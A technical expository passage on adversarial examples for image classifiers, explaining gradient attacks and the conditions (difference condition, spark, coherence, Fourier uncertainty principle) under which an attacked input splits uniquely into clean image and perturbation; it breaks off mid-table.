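# Separating an attacked input into clean signal and perturbation: when the split is unique and what sparsity contributes

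## The additive attack model and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that an attacker has altered, usually by very little, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Separating such an input means finding both the original and what the attacker added, given only the altered version. The attacks come from computer security, but most of the theory comes from signal processing, where researchers have long studied when a sum of two signals determines its parts.

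Images are the usual test case. An image classifier is a function that takes an image, encoded as a vector of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the standard encoding, in which a grey image of h by w pixels is a vector of hw intensities between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The classifier is nearly always a neural network. Training adjusts its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the correct label.

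Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a tiny change to an image can change its label. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which moves each input value of a photograph up or down by 0.007. This is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, and a person sees no difference. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the clean image shows a panda, and the network, GoogLeNet, labels the altered image a gibbon.

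In symbols, the attacked input is

x' = x + δ

where x is the clean signal (the input before the attacker changed it) and δ is the perturbation (what the attacker added). The attacker knows all three. A defender usually has only x', and many different pairs (x, δ) have the same sum, so the defender needs further assumptions about both parts.

Some of those assumptions concern the size of δ. Any altered image can be written as such a sum by defining δ as x' − x, so the model excludes nothing until it limits δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, limit it by fixing a set of allowed perturbations, here called the perturbation set, before they discuss attack or defence. This set usually contains every δ below a certain size. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, also study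 slight rotations of the image as an attack. A slight rotation generally falls outside such a set because it changes pixel values a great deal along every edge, even though the picture looks almost the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why changes too small to see can matter. The model scores an input by the weighted sum w·x, so the attack changes the score by w·δ. If every entry of δ has size ε and the sign of the matching weight, the change is εmn, where n is the number of entries and m the average size of a weight. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, the score moves by 0.7 for 1,000 entries and by 105 for 150,000, roughly the number in a 224 by 224 colour image, although each entry still changes by only 0.007. They think neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

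### Four measures of size

For a vector v with n entries and a number p ≥ 1, the ℓp norm is

‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Attack papers use p = 1, p = 2 and the limit p = ∞, together with a count called ℓ0. The four values for the vector v = (3, 0, −4, 0) are as follows.

- ℓ0, the number of nonzero entries, is 2.
- ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values, is 3 + 4 = 7.
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length, is √(9 + 16) = 5.
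- ℓ∞, the largest absolute value, is 4.

Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling v leaves it at 2. Its value also depends on what one counts. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels differs, whereas counting vector entries can give three for the same pixel.

The measures allow very different perturbations. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.007, the attacker may change every entry, each by at most 0.007. Under an ℓ0 limit of 10, the attacker can turn ten entries from black to white but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. None of the measures perfectly captures how similar two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that treats such norms as reasonable approximations, but they decline to say which is best. They use ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because most earlier papers used one of those three.

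### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker who wants a wrong label looks for the δ within the size limit ε that maximises the loss. This is hard for a neural network, so the standard shortcut is to use a linear approximation of the loss near x. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each input value. Adding δ then raises the loss by about g·δ, so the attacker chooses the δ within the limit that maximises this product.

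The best δ depends on the norm. Under an ℓ1 limit, a unit of change raises the loss most at the entry where g is largest in absolute value, so the attacker puts the whole change there. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points in the direction of g. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each entry can change by up to ε, so the attacker changes every entry by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, write the three solutions as below, where a has the sign of g's largest entry in absolute value at that entry's position and zeros elsewhere. The worked column uses g = (2, −1, 4, −2), whose ℓ2 norm is 5, and ε = 1.

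| Limit on δ | One-step attack | δ for the example | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε a | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| ℓ2 | ε g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.4, −0.2, 0.8, −0.4) | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | ε sign(g) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 |

The ℓ1 attack is sparse, meaning nearly all its entries are zero. The other two are dense: they change most or all entries, except those where the gradient is exactly zero. The ℓ∞ formula is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example.

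Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient at each step from the current altered image. After each step, it projects the result onto the perturbation set, replacing it with the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ limit, projection clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.

δ is harder to predict with PGD than with the one-step formulas. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on the same image from many random starting points. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points were far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. Someone who has the clean image, the network and the attack method therefore still needs the starting point to determine δ.

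The term "ℓ1 attack" also doesn't reliably mean "sparse attack". Tramèr and Boneh point out that changing a single entry per step is slow, and their alternative, Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE), updates every entry whose gradient is above a chosen percentile. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, change a random number of entries, between 5 and 20, at each step. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far each entry can change, and *Mind the box* (2021) shows that under this constraint the best ℓ1 step itself spreads over several entries.

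*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tests how far an ℓ1 attack can spread and still work, by keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single entry. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median 97% of the attacks' success, while the effective number of changed entries, measured as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. Networks trained to resist attacks gave more mixed results. The broader perturbations are still not close to dense. In one ImageNet setting the budget is 20 and the cap is 4/255, so an attack that uses the whole budget must change at least 1,275 entries, a minimum that is under 1% of the entries in a 224 by 224 colour image. An ℓ1 limit makes sparse attacks likely but doesn't guarantee any particular number of changed entries, so a theory that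 needs that number has to assume it separately.

### Bases, dictionaries and sparsity

So far "sparse" has meant few nonzero pixel values. Clean photographs are almost never sparse in that sense, and the useful notion is wider.

A basis for vectors of length n is a set of n vectors that we can scale and add to build any vector of length n in exactly one way. The scaling factors are the coefficients. In the standard basis, (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0) and so on, the coefficients are the vector's entries. Another basis for length 4 consists of ½(1,1,1,1), ½(1,−1,1,−1), ½(1,1,−1,−1) and ½(1,−1,−1,1). A flat grey patch (1,1,1,1) has four nonzero entries but only one nonzero coefficient in this second basis. A vector is k-sparse in a basis if at most k of its coefficients are nonzero, so the patch is 4-sparse in the standard basis and 1-sparse in the second. Image denoising relies on the same effect with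 Fourier and wavelet bases, which represent pictures as sums of waves or small localised ripples.

The dense ℓ∞ attack from the table, (1, −1, 1, −1), happens to be 1-sparse in the second basis, so a perturbation can be dense in pixels but sparse in another representation.

A dictionary generalises a basis. It is a matrix D whose columns, called atoms, combine to build signals as x = Dc, where c is the vector of coefficients. D may have more columns than rows, in which case the coefficients are not unique. For example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the signal (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it is also 5 times the third. Someone who prefers sparse descriptions would choose the latter because it uses only one atom.

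Sometimes a dictionary's atoms fall into natural groups, called blocks. A signal is block-sparse when it needs only a few blocks, however many atoms it uses inside them. For example, if six atoms form three blocks of two, the coefficient vectors (0, 0, 2, −1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) both have two nonzero entries, but the first uses one block and the second uses two. Faces are the standard application. Photographs of one person under changing light lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so a new photograph of that person is roughly a combination of old ones. In a dictionary of training photographs with one block per person, the new photograph therefore needs only a single block. Thaker and colleagues extend block sparsity to perturbations, using blocks of known attacks.

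### Detecting, classifying, recovering

People who defend classifiers pursue at least four different aims, and success at one need not carry over to another.

Detection means deciding only whether an input has been tampered with. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as relatively easy, since a rough measure of distance from normal inputs can be enough. Robust classification means assigning the correct label despite the attack. The main method is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017 to reach over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under their strongest attacks. A robust classifier outputs a label but does not estimate x or δ.

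Recovering x means producing the clean signal. Recovering δ, or at least its type, is called reverse engineering of deceptions. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) cites a programme of that name at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In Gong and colleagues' version, the aim is to estimate δ from x', with some knowledge of the network under attack, and to infer from that estimate the true class and the part of the image the attacker exploited.

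Since δ = x' − x, an exact estimate of x gives an exact estimate of δ, but a close estimate of x can still give a poor estimate of δ. If the image has ℓ2 norm 100, the perturbation has norm 1, and the estimate of x is off by 1, then the error is 1% of the image and 100% of the perturbation. This is why ordinary denoising does poorly here. Gong and colleagues trained a denoising network to minimise pixel error alone, and the classifier gave its output the same label as the true clean image in only 42.8% of cases. *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021) therefore treats the perturbation, rather than the image, as the signal of interest.

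The correct label fixes only one decision, so someone who has it may still want δ, mostly for forensics. δ carries evidence about the attack method, which may be used again. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports near-perfect accuracy in identifying the attack from true perturbations, and 84.49% from perturbations estimated with simple signal processing. Even a crude estimate is therefore informative, though better ones could improve accuracy.

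The perturbation δ reveals only a limited amount about the attacker. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) describe an attacker by what they know about the model, what changes they can make and what they want. They prove that for any observed attack on a linear model, any two of these can be fixed arbitrarily and the third chosen to make the attack optimal. This holds even though the observer has the clean inputs. The ambiguity seems to do little practical harm, since defences built on an inferred attacker, quite possibly the wrong one, achieved about 90–100% of the robustness gain that the true attacker's details would have given. Their experiments cover linear and polynomial models, which are much simpler than image networks.

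### Three questions about the pair

Claims about splitting x' into x and δ can fail in three separate ways, and it is easy to run them together.

More than one pair may fit x' and the assumptions about both parts. If only one fits, the pair is identifiable. Identifiability depends on the assumptions, so a better algorithm or a faster computer cannot change it.

An algorithm may fail to find the true pair even when it is unique. Suppose the assumptions allow exactly one pair in which δ changes 10 entries of a 784-pixel digit image. Trying every set of 10 positions would take about 2 × 10²² attempts. A faster method may return a wrong pair. Exact recovery means that the method returns the true pair with no error.

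Even when the split is unique, a small error in the input can change it by much more than the error itself. Real images contain rounding and sensor noise, and real signals fit their dictionaries only approximately. Suppose that clean signals are multiples of (1, 1) and perturbations are multiples of (1, 0.99). The attacked input (5, 4.98) then has a single solution, x = (3, 3) and δ = (2, 1.98). If the input's second entry changes by 0.01, to 4.97, the solution becomes x = (2, 2) and δ = (3, 2.97), so each entry of the clean signal changes by 1.

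Stable recovery is a weaker guarantee that the error in the estimated signal is at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. Thaker and colleagues note that the classical theory of sparse signals offers only this guarantee when all we know about δ is a bound on its ℓ2 norm.

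## Why one attacked input fits many pairs

If the attacked input is x' = (3, 1), the clean signal x could be (2, 0) with perturbation δ = (1, 1), or (5, 5) with perturbation (−2, −4). We can't tell from x' alone which pair is correct. Assumptions about x and δ must meet a single requirement to leave only one pair for every input.

### The difference condition

Let S be the signal set and P the perturbation set. Assume for now that the attacker may combine any x in S with any δ in P. Two pairs (x₁, δ₁) and (x₂, δ₂) give the same attacked input when x₁ + δ₁ = x₂ + δ₂, which is the same as

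x₁ − x₂ = δ₂ − δ₁

The left side is a difference of two clean signals, and the right side is a difference of two perturbations. This gives the difference condition: every attacked input has a unique split if and only if no nonzero vector is both a difference of two clean signals and a difference of two perturbations.

To prove it, suppose first that two different pairs give the same input, and let d = x₁ − x₂ = δ₂ − δ₁. Then d belongs to both sets of differences, and it is nonzero because otherwise the pairs would be the same. Conversely, suppose some nonzero d belongs to both sets, so that d = x₁ − x₂ = δ₂ − δ₁. Then x₁ + δ₁ = x₂ + δ₂, and this input has two splits.

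The condition covers all inputs at once, so a particular input can have a unique split even when the condition fails. Suppose x is either 0 or 1 and δ is any number from −0.6 to 0.6. The input 0.5 has two splits, 0 + 0.5 and 1 − 0.5. The input −0.3 has only one, because x = 1 would need δ = −1.3.

Bourrier, Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems*, study the more general problem of when a decoder, meaning any rule that turns measurements back into signals, can work for a given linear measurement. The answer depends on whether the measurement sends the difference between two distinct allowed signals to zero. Here the "signal" is the pair (x, δ) and the measurement is addition, which sends a pair to zero exactly when δ = −x. For signals that fit the assumptions exactly, their requirement is then the difference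 condition. One of their examples, isolating one sound source in a recording that mixes several, is very similar to separating an attacked input.

### What a size limit achieves

Without assumptions, every vector x is a possible clean signal, since the perturbation can be δ = x' − x. Restricting only x or only δ doesn't help much. If a defender knows that x is one of 60,000 stored images but knows nothing about δ, all 60,000 images remain possible.

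Perturbations are usually limited in size by ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in some norm. By the triangle inequality, the difference of two such perturbations has norm at most 2ε. Every vector d with norm at most 2ε is also such a difference, because d = d/2 − (−d/2) and both d/2 and −d/2 have norm at most ε. So the split is always unique only if any two distinct clean signals are more than 2ε apart. If two are 2ε apart or closer, their midpoint is an attacked input that fits both.

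Photographs fail this test. Take ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice, and compare a photograph with a copy in which every pixel is 1/255 brighter. Both are valid clean images. If the defender receives the brighter one, the attacker may have done nothing, or may have started from the darker one and added 1/255 everywhere. The same problem arises for any set of signals that can vary continuously, because it contains distinct signals that are arbitrarily close together. A smaller ε narrows the range of possible clean signals, but some inputs still have more than one.

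The same distance test can determine the label even when it leaves x open. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far images in four datasets are from the nearest image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212, while 2ε was 0.062. The distances in the other three datasets also exceeded 2ε, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images. The margin can be small. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, report a distance of 0.067 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 2ε is about 0.063 if ε is again 8/255. These distances come from finite samples, so closer images with different labels may exist outside them.

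### Lines and subspaces

A subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent in more dimensions. Subtracting one vector in a subspace from another gives a vector in the same subspace. If the signal set and the perturbation set are both subspaces, each set of differences is therefore the subspace itself, and the split is unique exactly when the two subspaces meet only at zero. Their dimensions then add up to at most n, the number of entries in x'. Finding the pair only requires solving linear equations.

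An example in the plane shows how this differs from a size limit. Suppose the clean signals lie on the horizontal axis, so x = (s, 0), and x' = (3, 1) as before. If δ lies on the 45° line, it has the form (t, t). The second entry of x' is 1, so t = 1, and the only pair that fits is x = (2, 0) and δ = (1, 1).

If we drop the 45° line and assume only that ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.25, many pairs fit. Since δ = (3 − s, 1), the limit requires (3 − s)² + 1 ≤ 1.5625, which holds for every s from 2.25 to 3.75. The clean signal can therefore be anywhere from (2.25, 0) to (3.75, 0). A defender who picks the smallest perturbation, (0, 1), estimates that x = (3, 0), which is off by 0.75 if the attacker used (0.75, 1) and the clean signal was (2.25, 0). A defender who assumes both the 45° line and the size limit finds no pair, because (1, 1) has length 1.41, and can conclude that one of the assumptions is wrong.

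Finally, suppose δ lies on a line of slope 0.1, so δ = (t, 0.1t). Then t = 10, δ = (10, 1) and x = (−7, 0). The split is unique again, but it is sensitive to small errors in x'. If the second entry of x' is 1.01 instead of 1, then t = 10.1 and x = (−7.1, 0), so an error of 0.01 in the input changes the recovered clean signal by 0.1. With the 45° line, the same error changes it by only 0.01.

We can measure this fragility with the smallest constant C for which any two allowed pairs satisfy

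‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ ≤ C ‖x'₁ − x'₂‖₂

For two lines at an angle θ, C is 1/sin θ, which is 1.41 at 45° and about 10 for a slope of 0.1. It grows without limit as the angle approaches zero. Bourrier and colleagues show that an inequality of this type, with an extra term for signals that fit the assumptions only approximately, is essentially necessary and sufficient for a stable decoder to exist. If a decoder keeps its error within fixed multiples of the noise and the misfit, the inequality holds with the same constants. Conversely, if the inequality holds, some decoder achieves constants at most twice as large, up to an arbitrarily small extra error. They were also surprised to find that a decoder doesn't need to know the noise level in advance, since not knowing it multiplies the error bound by only another constant.

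### Unions of subspaces

A defender rarely knows which subspace to use. With face photographs, for example, each person has a subspace, but the defender usually doesn't know who is in the picture. The signal set is then a union of subspaces S₁, S₂ and so on, one per person. The perturbation set may also be a union of subspaces P₁, P₂ and so on, perhaps one per type of attack.

Uniqueness is harder to get here because the two clean signals in a difference can come from different subspaces. Their difference lies in the sum Sᵢ + Sⱼ, which contains every vector of Sᵢ added to every vector of Sⱼ. The difference condition becomes

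(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) ∩ (Pₖ + Pₗ) = {0} for all i, j, k and l

An attacked input can have more than one split even when each signal subspace meets each perturbation subspace only at zero. Suppose the clean signals lie on either the horizontal or the vertical axis, and the perturbations lie on the 45° line. Each axis meets that line only at zero, yet (3, 1) is both (2, 0) + (1, 1) and (0, −2) + (3, 3). A defender who knew which axis held the signal would find only one split. Without that knowledge, the split is ambiguous because the two axes together span the whole plane, which includes the 45° line.

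*Sampling in a Union of Frame Generated Subspaces* (Anastasio and Cabrelli, 2009) credits Lu and Do with the general result that a linear measurement map is one-to-one on a union of subspaces exactly when it is one-to-one on every sum of two of them. The number of measurements must therefore be at least the dimension of the largest such sum. In our problem there are n measurements, so n must be at least dim(Sᵢ + Sⱼ) + dim(Pₖ + Pₗ) for all i, j, k and l.

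Suppose a digit image has 784 pixels, and every signal subspace and every perturbation subspace has dimension 200. If the defender knows which two subspaces the attacker used, their dimensions add up to 400 and the split can be unique. If the defender doesn't know, two possible splits may use different subspaces, so uniqueness depends on the sum of two signal subspaces and the sum of two perturbation subspaces. If each sum has dimension 400, the total is 800, which is more than 784, so some inputs must have more than one split. Sparse signals also form a union of subspaces, one for each set of positions where the coefficients can be nonzero, and a strict enough limit on the number of nonzero coefficients keeps the dimension of the signal sums small.

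### When the defender knows how the attacker computes δ

Real attacks are more constrained than assumed above, where the attacker could combine any clean signal with any allowed perturbation. As Thaker and colleagues note, δ depends on the type of attack, the loss, the network and x itself. A defender who knows the network and the attack can therefore rule out any pair for which running the attack on x would not produce δ.

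If the attack computes the perturbation A(x) from the clean signal x, the pair is unique when no two clean signals give the same x + A(x). This condition is easier to satisfy than the difference condition because each clean signal has only one perturbation. It still fails for some very simple classifiers.

In this example, a classifier returns the sign of w·x, with w = (1, −2). The attacker uses the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.5, which moves every entry of the input by 0.5 in the direction that pushes w·x away from the correct sign. If the clean label is +1, the attacker lowers w·x with δ = (−0.5, 0.5). If it is −1, the attacker raises w·x with δ = (0.5, −0.5). The defender knows the classifier and the attack method, receives x' = (0.4, 0.1), and subtracts each possible δ in turn.

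| Assumed clean label | Candidate x | w·x | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (0.9, −0.4) | 1.7 | (0.4, 0.1) |
| −1 | (−0.1, 0.6) | −1.3 | (0.4, 0.1) |

Both candidates are consistent, because each has the label we assumed for it and the attack turns each into x'. The same is true for every successful attack. The attack changes w·x by 1.5, so both candidates are consistent whenever w·x' is between −1.5 and 1.5, and every successful attack ends in that range.

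Since w·x' = 0.2, the classifier gives x' the label +1. If the defender also knows that the attack changed the label, the clean label must have been −1, and only (−0.1, 0.6) remains.

That answer also relies on knowing ε. If the defender knows only that the attack changed the label, the clean signal could be (0.4 − ε, 0.1 + ε) for any ε above 1/15. These points form a half-line, and all of them have the label −1.

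Some attacks make x impossible to recover even when the defender knows every detail of the attack. Suppose the attacker moves x to the nearest point on the decision boundary, the line where w·x = 0 and the label changes. The clean signals (0.5, 0) and (0.7, −0.4) both end at (0.4, 0.2), as does every other point on the line through them. In practice the attacker goes slightly past the boundary to change the label. The defender can then tell from x' which side x came from, but not how far it was from the boundary.

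Knowing that the label changed narrows down the clean label less when there are more classes. It leaves one possible clean label with two classes and nine with ten. Suppose classes A, B and C have the scores 2x₁ + x₂, −2x₁ + x₂ and 0, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. The attacker again has ε = 0.5 and raises the score of C relative to that of the correct class. The clean signals (0.5, 0.3), in class A, and (−0.5, 0.3), in class B, both become (0, −0.2), which the classifier assigns to C. A defender who knows the classifier, the attack, ε and that the label changed still can't determine whether the clean label was A or B.

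For a neural network, the gradient also changes with x, so the defender needs the unknown clean signal to compute the perturbation. With the one-step sign attack and a known ε, the number of candidates is finite. Ignoring entries where the gradient is exactly zero, each entry of δ is ε or −ε, and the defender could test every combination by running the attack on x' − δ and checking whether it returns δ. But a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, about 10²³⁶, and several may pass.

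Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Thaker and colleagues use the fact that such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each one. Inside a region the problem resembles the linear examples, but the defender doesn't know which region x was in, and the attack may have pushed the input into another. If the attack used projected gradient descent, its random starting point is also unknown.

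### Attacking the input again to recover its label

In the two-class example, knowing that the attack succeeded was enough to recover the clean label. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) turns this into a practical method for neural networks. A separate detector flags an input as attacked. The method then attacks that input again, lowering the network's confidence in the current label until the label changes, and takes the new label as its estimate of the clean label. The method needs no training and no knowledge of the first attack.

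The reasoning is that most attacks stop soon after crossing a decision boundary, so a small push should send the input back across it. In our example, the second attack moves x' from (0.4, 0.1) along (−1, 1) and crosses the boundary near (0.33, 0.17). At that point x' has the correct label, −1, and has moved 13% of the way back to the clean signal. Morimoto and colleagues justify the direction of the push under three assumptions: the input is very close to the boundary of its original class, all classes except the original and current ones have low scores, and the network is close to linear.

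The tests covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used seven attacks, two of which had no access to the network's gradients. Each combination of attack and dataset included 1,000 images that the network classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The second attack was one of three simple gradient methods. When the first attacker was not aiming for a particular wrong label, the method recovered the original label in at least 91% of cases for every combination. It also recovered at least 97% of labels in a test on spoken commands.

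Their measurements also show that this reveals little about the pair. The table gives CIFAR-10 results when the second attack uses the fast gradient sign method. Alignment is 1 if the second attack points straight back towards x and 0 if it is perpendicular to that direction.

| First attack | Average ℓ2 size of δ | Average ℓ2 size of second attack | Alignment | Labels recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
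| Fast gradient sign | 1.139 | 0.0061 | 0.448 | 99.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.157 | 0.0028 | 0.568 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump (no gradients) | 0.468 | 0.0028 | 0.210 | 100% |
| LocalSearch (no gradients) | 5.756 | 0.0352 | 0.001 | 91.1% |

The second attack covers less than 2% of the distance back to x in all four rows. For LocalSearch, it moves almost perpendicular to the direction of x but usually still finds the right label. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that such inputs sit in a small pocket of the wrong class that juts into the region of the original class, so many directions lead out to the right label. Even an accurate direction is not enough to determine x. When they used DeepFool, a method that looks for the nearest boundary, against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the alignment rose to 0.978. The defender then knows roughly the line on which x lies, but the second attack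 stops after about 0.2% of the distance, and the defender cannot tell from it how much further to go.

The method does much worse when the attacker chooses the wrong label. In these tests, the attacks targeted the class that the network ranked second, third, fourth or fifth for the clean image. For one-step sign attacks, the method recovered 92–99% of labels when the target was the second-ranked class, but only 12–17% when it was the fifth. Attacks that take many small steps were easier to undo, and the method still recovered 52–95% of labels for the fifth-ranked class. In some failures, a third class lay between the wrong class and the original one, so the second attack crossed into that class and stopped. In others, the two classes were neighbours but the second attack moved in the wrong direction.

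The method also depends heavily on the detector. If the detector flags a clean image, the second attack replaces a correct label with a wrong one. With one detector on CIFAR-10, the full system labeled about 90% of attacked images correctly but only 86% of clean ones. With a more cautious detector, it labeled 96% of clean images correctly but only about 75% of attacked ones.

Morimoto and colleagues report no adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the second attack and plans for it. Such an attacker could push the input further past the boundary, or stop where the nearest other class is not the original one. The results for one-step attacks on low-ranked classes suggest that either plan could work well.

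## How sparsity in two different bases makes the pair unique

Suppose the clean signal is sparse in one basis and the perturbation is sparse in another. Donoho and Huo (2001), in *Uncertainty principles and ideal atomic decomposition*, studied this case for a signal made of spikes (single nonzero entries) and sinusoids. Either spikes or sinusoids alone can build any signal, so the split is ambiguous until we limit how many of each the signal may contain. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, applied the idea to attacked images, where the spikes are the pixels the attacker changed.

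Let x = Dc, where D is a fixed dictionary with unit-length atoms and c has at most k nonzero coefficients. Let δ have at most t nonzero entries. Then

x' = Dc + δ = [D I] (c, δ)

Here I is the identity matrix, whose columns are the single-pixel vectors. The matrix [D I] is D and I side by side, and the vector (c, δ) is c stacked on top of δ. The attacked input is therefore a combination of at most k + t columns of [D I].

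### Counting dependent columns

If two pairs give the same x', subtracting one from the other gives

D(c₁ − c₂) + (δ₁ − δ₂) = 0

This is a combination of at most 2k + 2t columns of [D I] that adds up to zero. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them is zero although not all the weights are. If 2k + 2t is less than the spark, every weight above must be zero and the two pairs are the same. The pair is therefore unique whenever

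k + t < spark([D I]) / 2

The four-entry basis from earlier contains b₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and b₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1). Their sum is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is also the sum of the first two pixel vectors, so these four columns are dependent. No smaller set of columns is dependent, so the spark is 4 and the rule requires k + t < 2. Even one coefficient and one changed pixel exceed this limit, though longer signals allow a larger total.

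The spark rule is sufficient but not necessary. The exact requirement is the difference condition, that no nonzero vector is both 2k-sparse in D and 2t-sparse in pixels. The spark rule does not account for how the k + t nonzero values divide between the two parts. It also guarantees that c is unique, which we don't need. If D contains the same atom twice, the spark is 2, so the rule guarantees nothing, but x may still be unique even though c is not.

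The spark is also hard to compute. For a 784-pixel image and a basis D, the joined matrix has 1,568 columns, and checking every set of ten columns would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ tests.

Coherence gives a weaker rule that is easy to check. The coherence μ is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, so for this matrix it takes about 1.2 million inner products. To connect it to the spark, suppose that s columns a₁, …, aₛ are dependent, with weights z₁, …, zₛ, and let zⱼ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the zero sum with aⱼ gives

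|zⱼ| ≤ μ × (sum of the other |zᵢ|) ≤ μ(s − 1)|zⱼ|

Dividing by |zⱼ| gives s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and the pair is unique whenever

k + t < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

This works for any dictionary. Earlier work considered pairs of bases, and *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) studies sparse representation in general dictionaries.

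When D is an orthonormal basis, meaning that its atoms have unit length and are perpendicular to each other, there is a better bound. Perpendicular atoms have inner product zero, so μ is just the largest absolute entry of D. Let d be a vector of length 1 with p nonzero coefficients in D and q nonzero pixels. Each coefficient is the inner product of d with an atom whose entries are at most μ, so it is at most μ‖d‖₁. With q nonzero pixels, ‖d‖₁ is at most √q, and each squared coefficient is at most μ²q. The squared coefficients add up to 1 and only p of them are nonzero, so 1 ≤ pqμ², or

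pq ≥ 1/μ²

*Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery* (Riegler and Bölcskei, 2018) credits this inequality to *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases* (Elad and Bruckstein, 2002). Since p + q ≥ 2√(pq), it follows that p + q ≥ 2/μ. If two different pairs had the same sum, the difference of their clean signals would have p ≤ 2k and q ≤ 2t. The pair is therefore unique whenever k + t < 1/μ. For small μ, this bound is nearly twice the general limit and improves on Donoho and Huo's earlier result by about the same factor.

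### Fourier waves and single pixels

In the Fourier basis for signals with n entries, the wave of frequency ω has the entry e^(2πiωj/n)/√n at position j. Every entry has absolute value 1/√n, so μ = 1/√n. No orthonormal basis has a lower coherence with the pixels, because the squared absolute values of each atom's n entries add up to 1, so they cannot all be below 1/n.

With this μ, the product inequality becomes the uncertainty principle for Fourier and pixel bases: for any nonzero signal, the number of nonzero pixels times the number of nonzero frequencies is at least n. *Good cyclic codes and the uncertainty principle* (2017) attributes it to Donoho and Stark's *Uncertainty Principles and Signal Recovery* (1989). The difference between two clean signals has at most 2k frequencies and the difference between two perturbations has at most 2t pixels, so the pair is unique whenever

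4kt < n

For n = 16, μ is 1/4 and the rules so far give the following limits.

| Rule | Limit | Values of (k, t) allowed, both at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General coherence bound | k + t < 2.5 | (1, 1) |
| Bound for two orthonormal bases | k + t < 4 | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) |
| Uncertainty principle | kt < 4 | (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) |

The pair is unique with two frequencies and one changed pixel, where 4kt = 8, but may not be with two of each, where 4kt = 16. The counterexample comes from the comb, a signal with ones at positions 0, 4, 8 and 12 and zeros elsewhere. The comb is the sum of the four waves with frequencies 0, 4, 8 and 12. Each wave equals ¼ at the positions of the ones, so the waves add up to 1 there, and they cancel at all other positions. The comb therefore has four nonzero pixels and four nonzero frequencies, and the product of these two counts is 16.

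To get two rival pairs, we split the comb's waves between two clean signals and its pixels between two perturbations. Let x₁ be the sum of waves 0 and 8, and let x₂ be minus the sum of waves 4 and 12. Then x₁ − x₂ is the comb. Let δ₁ be −1 at positions 8 and 12, and let δ₂ be 1 at positions 0 and 4, so that δ₂ − δ₁ is also the comb. The table shows only the even positions because all the odd entries are zero.

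| Position | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| δ₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
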